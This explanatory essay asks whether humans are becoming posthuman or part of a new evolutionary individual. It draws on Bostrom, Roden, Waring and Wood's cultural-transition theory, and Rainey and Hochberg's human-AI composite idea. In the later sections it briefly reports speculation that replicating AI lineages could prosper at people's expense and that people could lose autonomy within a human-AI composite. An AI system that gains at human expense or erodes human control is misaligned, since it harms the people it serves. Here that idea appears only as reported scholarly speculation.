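1. The person uses AI for a task, and taking it away leaves their habits of thought unchanged.
2. AI organises or retrieves information, while the person sets the goals and judges the results.
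3. The two develop stable routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's last.
4. Shared records make the later behaviour of both depend on their history together.
5. The two maintain and revise the same memories, and use them in many kinds of thinking.

Shi considers the second level common, the third emerging and the fourth possible with AI agents, but finds no evidence of the fifth. Heavy use doesn't move a person to a higher level, so a driver who would be lost without a navigation system may still be on the second. Evidence for the fifth would have to show both that a person's recollections changed the AI's record and that what the AI retrieved measurably changed how the person later remembered or reasoned. Psychologists could test this, which makes it a better criterion than Otto's for judging whether something new has happened.

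### Posthuman capacities

Bostrom's 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. The capacities he named are staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling.

No present-day person clearly meets this definition. Nobody has lived past 122, and no implant or embryo edit has raised anyone's intelligence above the natural range. The definition does not quantify "greatly", so borderline cases are likely, but there are none yet in health or emotion.

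Alpöge is the best candidate for a posthuman thinker, if Claude was part of his mind when they proved the Riemann hypothesis. But Claude's new steps fail Otto's test. Bostrom's examples of thinking also include the ability to understand mathematics, and Alpöge does not yet fully understand the proof. Counting what people achieve with partners would also make the standard far too easy to meet, since teams have been designing and building airliners for a century, which no single person could do.

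Under Bostrom's definition, humanity could change in kind quickly. The definition does not mention ancestry or inheritance, so a drug that kept people healthy to 200 would make adults alive today posthuman without changing any of their genes, though nobody has such a drug.

### Leaving the human system

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden proposed a criterion for being posthuman based on independence. He calls the whole network of interdependent people, tools and institutions the "Wide Human". Under his disconnection thesis, a being is posthuman if technical change has made it able to leave this network and act on its own, or if it descends from such a being.

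Nobody meets this criterion either. A person with a brain implant needs surgeons, electricity and the company that made the device. AI systems need chips, power stations and staff. Farm horses that escape and run wild have left the network, but not through technical change, so they don't count.

A woman with ten times the normal memory who still shops, works and pays rent would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's. An AI system that could maintain its own hardware and power supply without people would be posthuman by Roden's definition, although it had never been human. Roden's transition could therefore happen without any human changing, so it is weak support for the claim that humans are turning into something else.

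So far, technology has mostly moved people away from disconnection by making them more dependent on others. A hunter-gatherer band could feed and clothe itself, whereas someone with a pacemaker depends on thousands of strangers. Roden also argued that we cannot know in advance what posthumans would be like, because they would have left the system that formed our ideas. This is a reason to doubt detailed descriptions of life after a merger with machines, but outsiders could still check his criterion by observing whether a being survives without human support.

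### How a new individual evolves

Evolutionary biologists have a more exact account of how new kinds of being arise. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of "major transitions" in which life became more complex. Genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe began living inside another to form the complex cell, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. In such an event, which biologists now call an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit, and natural selection acts on the whole.

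Maynard Smith and Szathmáry put human societies and language last on their list. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the main criticism of this entry, that language changed how people store and transmit information but did not bind free-living individuals into a larger individual that reproduces as a unit.

Selection can act on groups as units only if the groups vary, some leave more offspring groups than others, and offspring groups resemble their parents. Honeybee colonies meet all three conditions, because colonies differ, a successful colony splits to found new ones, and the bees in a new colony descend from the old queen.

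It is hard to see how a loose group could begin to pass them. Reproduction is complicated, so selection should have had to build it, but selection can't act on groups until they reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the surroundings can supply what the group lacks. He calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment:

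1. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of red and green bacteria, which together looked yellow.
2. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to yellow and discarded the rest.
3. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each survivor and used them to start 60 new wells.

After 35 rounds, the selected wells still held both colours. When the researchers chose the 30 survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every well. The bacteria could not reproduce as a mixture, so the researchers did this for them, and selection on mixtures then outweighed selection on cells. Rainey expects that, with more time, the two colours would evolve to depend on each other and no longer need the researchers. The experiment did not get that far, so this step remains theoretical.

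### Culture as the main system of inheritance

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021), two researchers at the University of Maine, argue that culture is causing humans to go through a transition of this kind. They define culture as everything people learn from one another, including language, customs, institutions and technology, and argue that it is replacing genes as the main way people inherit what they need to survive. Waring and Wood expect the cultural group to replace the single person as the unit that evolves, because groups hold most useful culture, such as medicine or farming.

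Their case depends on speed. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint of a paper published in 2025, compare the two systems with an equation from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S/G

ΔZ is the yearly change in a trait's average. S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the whole population and the average of those who pass the trait on. The heritability h² is the share of variation that people inherit. G is the generation time. For genes, it is the time between the births of parents and their children, which is two to three decades according to the 2021 paper. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds or decades.

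Suppose that a trait's heritability (h²) is 0.4 and that parents average half a standard deviation above the population mean for it. The trait then rises by 0.2 standard deviations per generation. The three cases in the table differ only in generation time.

| | Genetic trait | Skill that people pass on after a year | Language learned from parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 25 years | 1 year | 25 years |
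| Change per year | 0.008 standard deviations | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Change in 25 years | 0.2 standard deviations | 5 | 0.2 |

The skill changes 25 times as fast as the genetic trait. Copying errors could lower its heritability, and learning from many people could lower S, but their product would have to fall to a twenty-fifth of the genetic figure to cancel the advantage. Waring and Wood add that teachers correct mistakes and learners choose whom to copy, which raises both. The last column shows that culture has no automatic advantage, since cultural and genetic generations are equally long when children learn something from their parents and pass it to their own children.

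The equation also leaves out deliberate improvement, the most distinctive feature of culture. An engineer can redesign a pump without waiting for worse pumps to lose customers. Breeders can ignore this kind of change because animals don't redesign their genes. The Price equation, a fuller formula from evolutionary theory, has one term for selection and another for change during transmission, and deliberate improvement belongs in the second. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) describes a literature "gripped by an analogy" between cultural and genetic change. Waring and Wood call their own use of the equation heuristic, and it works well as a rough argument about speed.

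In 2012, the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared changes in ancient tools with changes in animal bodies and found that culture changed faster, even after allowing for generation times. He also found that rates look higher when measured over shorter periods, so recent culture appears to change faster partly because its records are closer together. In 2020, Ben Lambert and colleagues found that pop songs, novels, cars and medical papers changed about as fast as many animal populations. Those animals breed much faster than people, so culture can still outpace human genes, but by less than a cultural generation time of seconds would suggest.

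### How far the transition has gone

Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. In the first, genes limit how much culture people can hold. Stone tools, for instance, hardly changed for nearly two million years, which many archaeologists attribute to the limits of early human minds. In the second, genes and culture reinforce each other, as when dairy farming spread together with the ability to digest milk in adulthood. In the last stage, culture solves problems before genes can respond. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives spectacles, fertility treatment and caesarean sections as examples. Waring and Wood think humanity has recently entered this last stage and is far from completing it.

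The evidence varies in quality. *Not by Selection Alone* notes that many researchers think the evidence for genes and culture evolving together is limited to a few cases, mainly milk digestion. The claim that caesareans have relaxed selection, so that daughters born this way are slightly more likely to need one themselves, comes from a mathematical model. In 2016 the biologist Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues used it to estimate that the share of babies too large for their mother's pelvis had risen by 10% to 20% over recent decades. That would be a small but real effect of medicine on human biology.

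To track the transition, Waring and Wood propose two indices that run from 0 to 1. One is the share of traits set by culture:

T_P = C/(C + G)

Here C is the share of the differences between people that culture explains, and G is now the share that genes explain. If culture explains 30% of the differences in a trait and genes explain 20%, the index is 0.6.

The other is the share of fitness set by groups, where fitness means how many surviving children a person has:

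T_ω = variance between groups / total variance

If two groups of equal size average 1.5 and 4.5 surviving children per member, with a variance of 3 within each group, the variance between the groups is 2.25 and the index is 2.25/5.25, or 0.43. Both indices should approach 1 as the transition proceeds.

Nobody has measured either index for humanity. Waring and Wood give formulas but no values, and they say it may be impossible to separate, for example, the genetic causes of cooperation from the cultural ones. According to the University of Maine, their team was still building models and planning to collect long-term data. They therefore base their judgement that the transition is accelerating on examples rather than measurements over time.

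The indices might also fall as the transition advanced. In a country where only some children go to school, schooling might explain 60% of the differences in reading ability and genes 20%, giving a T_P of 0.75. If the country then sent every child to a good school, schooling might explain 10% of the differences and genes 60%. T_P would drop to 0.14, even though everyone would now owe their reading to culture. T_ω has the same weakness. Since the 1960s, countries have become more alike in family size and child deaths, which by itself would lower T_ω.

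Waring asks people whether their genes or the country they live in matters more for how their lives turn out. The country matters far more when comparing people in Norway and Chad, but genes matter more when comparing two people from the same street in Oslo, so a useful index would first need to specify which people it compares.

Waring and Wood consider falling birth rates perhaps the strongest evidence for a new kind of individual, because people seem to put passing on culture ahead of passing on genes. But birth rates would also fall without such a change if parents had better contraception, lost fewer children and had to spend more to raise each one.

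### Are human groups too fluid?

The main doubts are about human groups. Waring and Wood report that Szathmáry wrote in 2015 that human group structure is "too transitory" for a major transition in a purely biological sense. In 2007, the biologist Stephen Stearns had suggested that humans were stalled partway through the transition from individual to group. Migration mixes the genes of different groups and trade makes groups depend on one another, so their genes and interests don't stay separate long enough for selection to favour one whole group over another.

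Waring and Wood reply that genetic mixing doesn't matter if culture is what groups inherit. People can marry across groups while the groups keep their own laws and languages. When the Kuba kingdom formed in central Africa, peoples who had been separate mixed genetically under one state. In 2009, Adrian Bell and colleagues compared neighbouring countries and found that the countries differed more than ten times as much in survey answers about values as in their genes. This measured difference is a good answer to the point about migration.

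The reply is less successful against Szathmáry. Cultural groups are fluid too, since people change jobs, religions and nationalities and belong to several groups at once. Waring and Wood accept this and argue that membership need not be exclusive or permanent, as long as groups influence who survives and reproduces. But a cell in a human body cannot join another body, and a worker bee cannot found a colony, whereas a couple can emigrate and raise a family elsewhere. If the parts do not have to lose the ability to reproduce on their own, the claim that humans are undergoing a transition comes close to the observation that people rely on society.

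Researchers who accept a human transition also disagree about its timing. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a 2023 collection, describes one proposal in which bands with their own cultures became proto-organisms at least half a million years ago, and possibly two million. In another, whole societies are slowly turning into crude organisms. Others point to the start of farming, and Rainey places the transition in the future. Biologists have no similar disagreement about whether honeybee colonies exist. These differences suggest that the criteria, as people apply them to humans, are too loose to identify an event.

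### Humans and AI as one individual

The future transition Rainey describes would join people to AI instead of to each other. He and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg described it in a 2025 opinion article, using the complex cell as their model. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". People would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

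*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) acknowledges that the idea is speculative, but Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of it. AI already influences who finds a partner, a job or a place to study. People train AI, and AI then changes how they behave. Those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it hard to stop.

These signs show dependence, which is common in nature and rarely produces a new individual. Billions of people would starve without wheat, and modern wheat would die out without farmers, but nobody considers a farmer and a wheat field to be one organism.

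Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, supplies the missing test. Variation, heredity and differences in reproduction must all apply to the composite, meaning the person and the AI together. He calls a transition autogenic when a lineage produces the new component itself, as people produced AI, and he warns that such a transition would be easy to miss because the component first looks like a tool. He describes three routes:

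| Route | How it works | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Companies retrain and update AI systems that last for generations and change the conditions in which people live and reproduce | Today's large language models broadly fit |
| Replicating AI | AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete, and some form lasting partnerships with people | Self-copying programs in research; no such partnership |
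| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems derived from the ones their parents used | Shared devices, accounts and settings; no dependable rule |

Persistent AI cannot create a new individual by itself, because only the people reproduce. It could come close if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Rainey compares the AI to the scaffold in the bacteria experiment, which changed what selection acted on without being part of the mixture.

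Replicating AI would follow the same path as the complex cell, which formed when two separate lineages came to survive and reproduce together. The main obstacle is conflict, since AI lineages could do well at people's expense. A stable partnership would need ways to punish or avoid partners that cheat. It is also unclear what counts as reproduction when engineers decide which systems to copy and how to change them.

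Inherited AI is Rainey's clearest candidate. In the scenario in his 2023 paper, society requires everyone to carry a device, and each child gets one with software copied from the parents' devices. Nobody would need to put anything in human eggs or sperm. If some combinations of person and software led to more children, and those children inherited both, selection would act on the combination.

### Which conditions hold now

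Human–AI pairs vary today. Some people use AI constantly and others never, and assistants that store past conversations differ from one user to the next. But many of these differences are shallow, because a few companies supply most of the underlying models.

There is hardly any heredity. A teenager's AI assistant probably has more in common with a classmate's than with the one the teenager's parents used at the same age, if they had one. Rainey points to families who share devices or set up accounts from the parents' data, but he describes this as cultural transmission. Researchers could test for heredity by checking whether people's AI systems resemble their parents' more than those of strangers of the same age.

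Nobody has shown that the AI people use affects how many children they have. Even if it did, selection on human-AI pairs would be slow. Suppose that families with one type of assistant have 2.2 children, other families have 2, and every child inherits the family's type. If 10% of families start with the better type, 22% have it after ten generations, or about 290 years. Companies now replace their models within a year or two, and one update can reach every user at once, which would erase the effects of centuries of selection.

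Rainey's more plausible case for the near future involves businesses, which vary and compete but seldom reproduce. If a company's routines, training and decisions were written into an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the versions that copied best. Managers would choose workers partly for how well they complied with the system. Restaurant chains already do something similar with their manuals, and AI would make the copies more exact. But workers live outside the firm and their children don't belong to it, so the firm could evolve without its staff becoming part of it as cells are part of a body.

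A true composite might not leave people in charge. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one became the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that selection on the composite would not depend on which partner had made the other, so people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Hochberg is less worried and notes that in many earlier transitions the parts lost autonomy but formed more complex and stable kinds of life. Those gains may not reassure people who would lose their own autonomy.

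In 2023 Rainey called some of these transitions "imminently realizable", because software is easy to copy. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* presents the 2026 work more cautiously, as a way to recognise a transition if one happens. Copying is easy, but it is difficult to establish a rule that ties each child to the parents' AI for many generations, and only governments or very strong customs could enforce one. Rainey worries that somebody might impose such a rule to control people. Without one, AI systems will keep changing many times within a human lifetime, and parents and children will keep using different ones.
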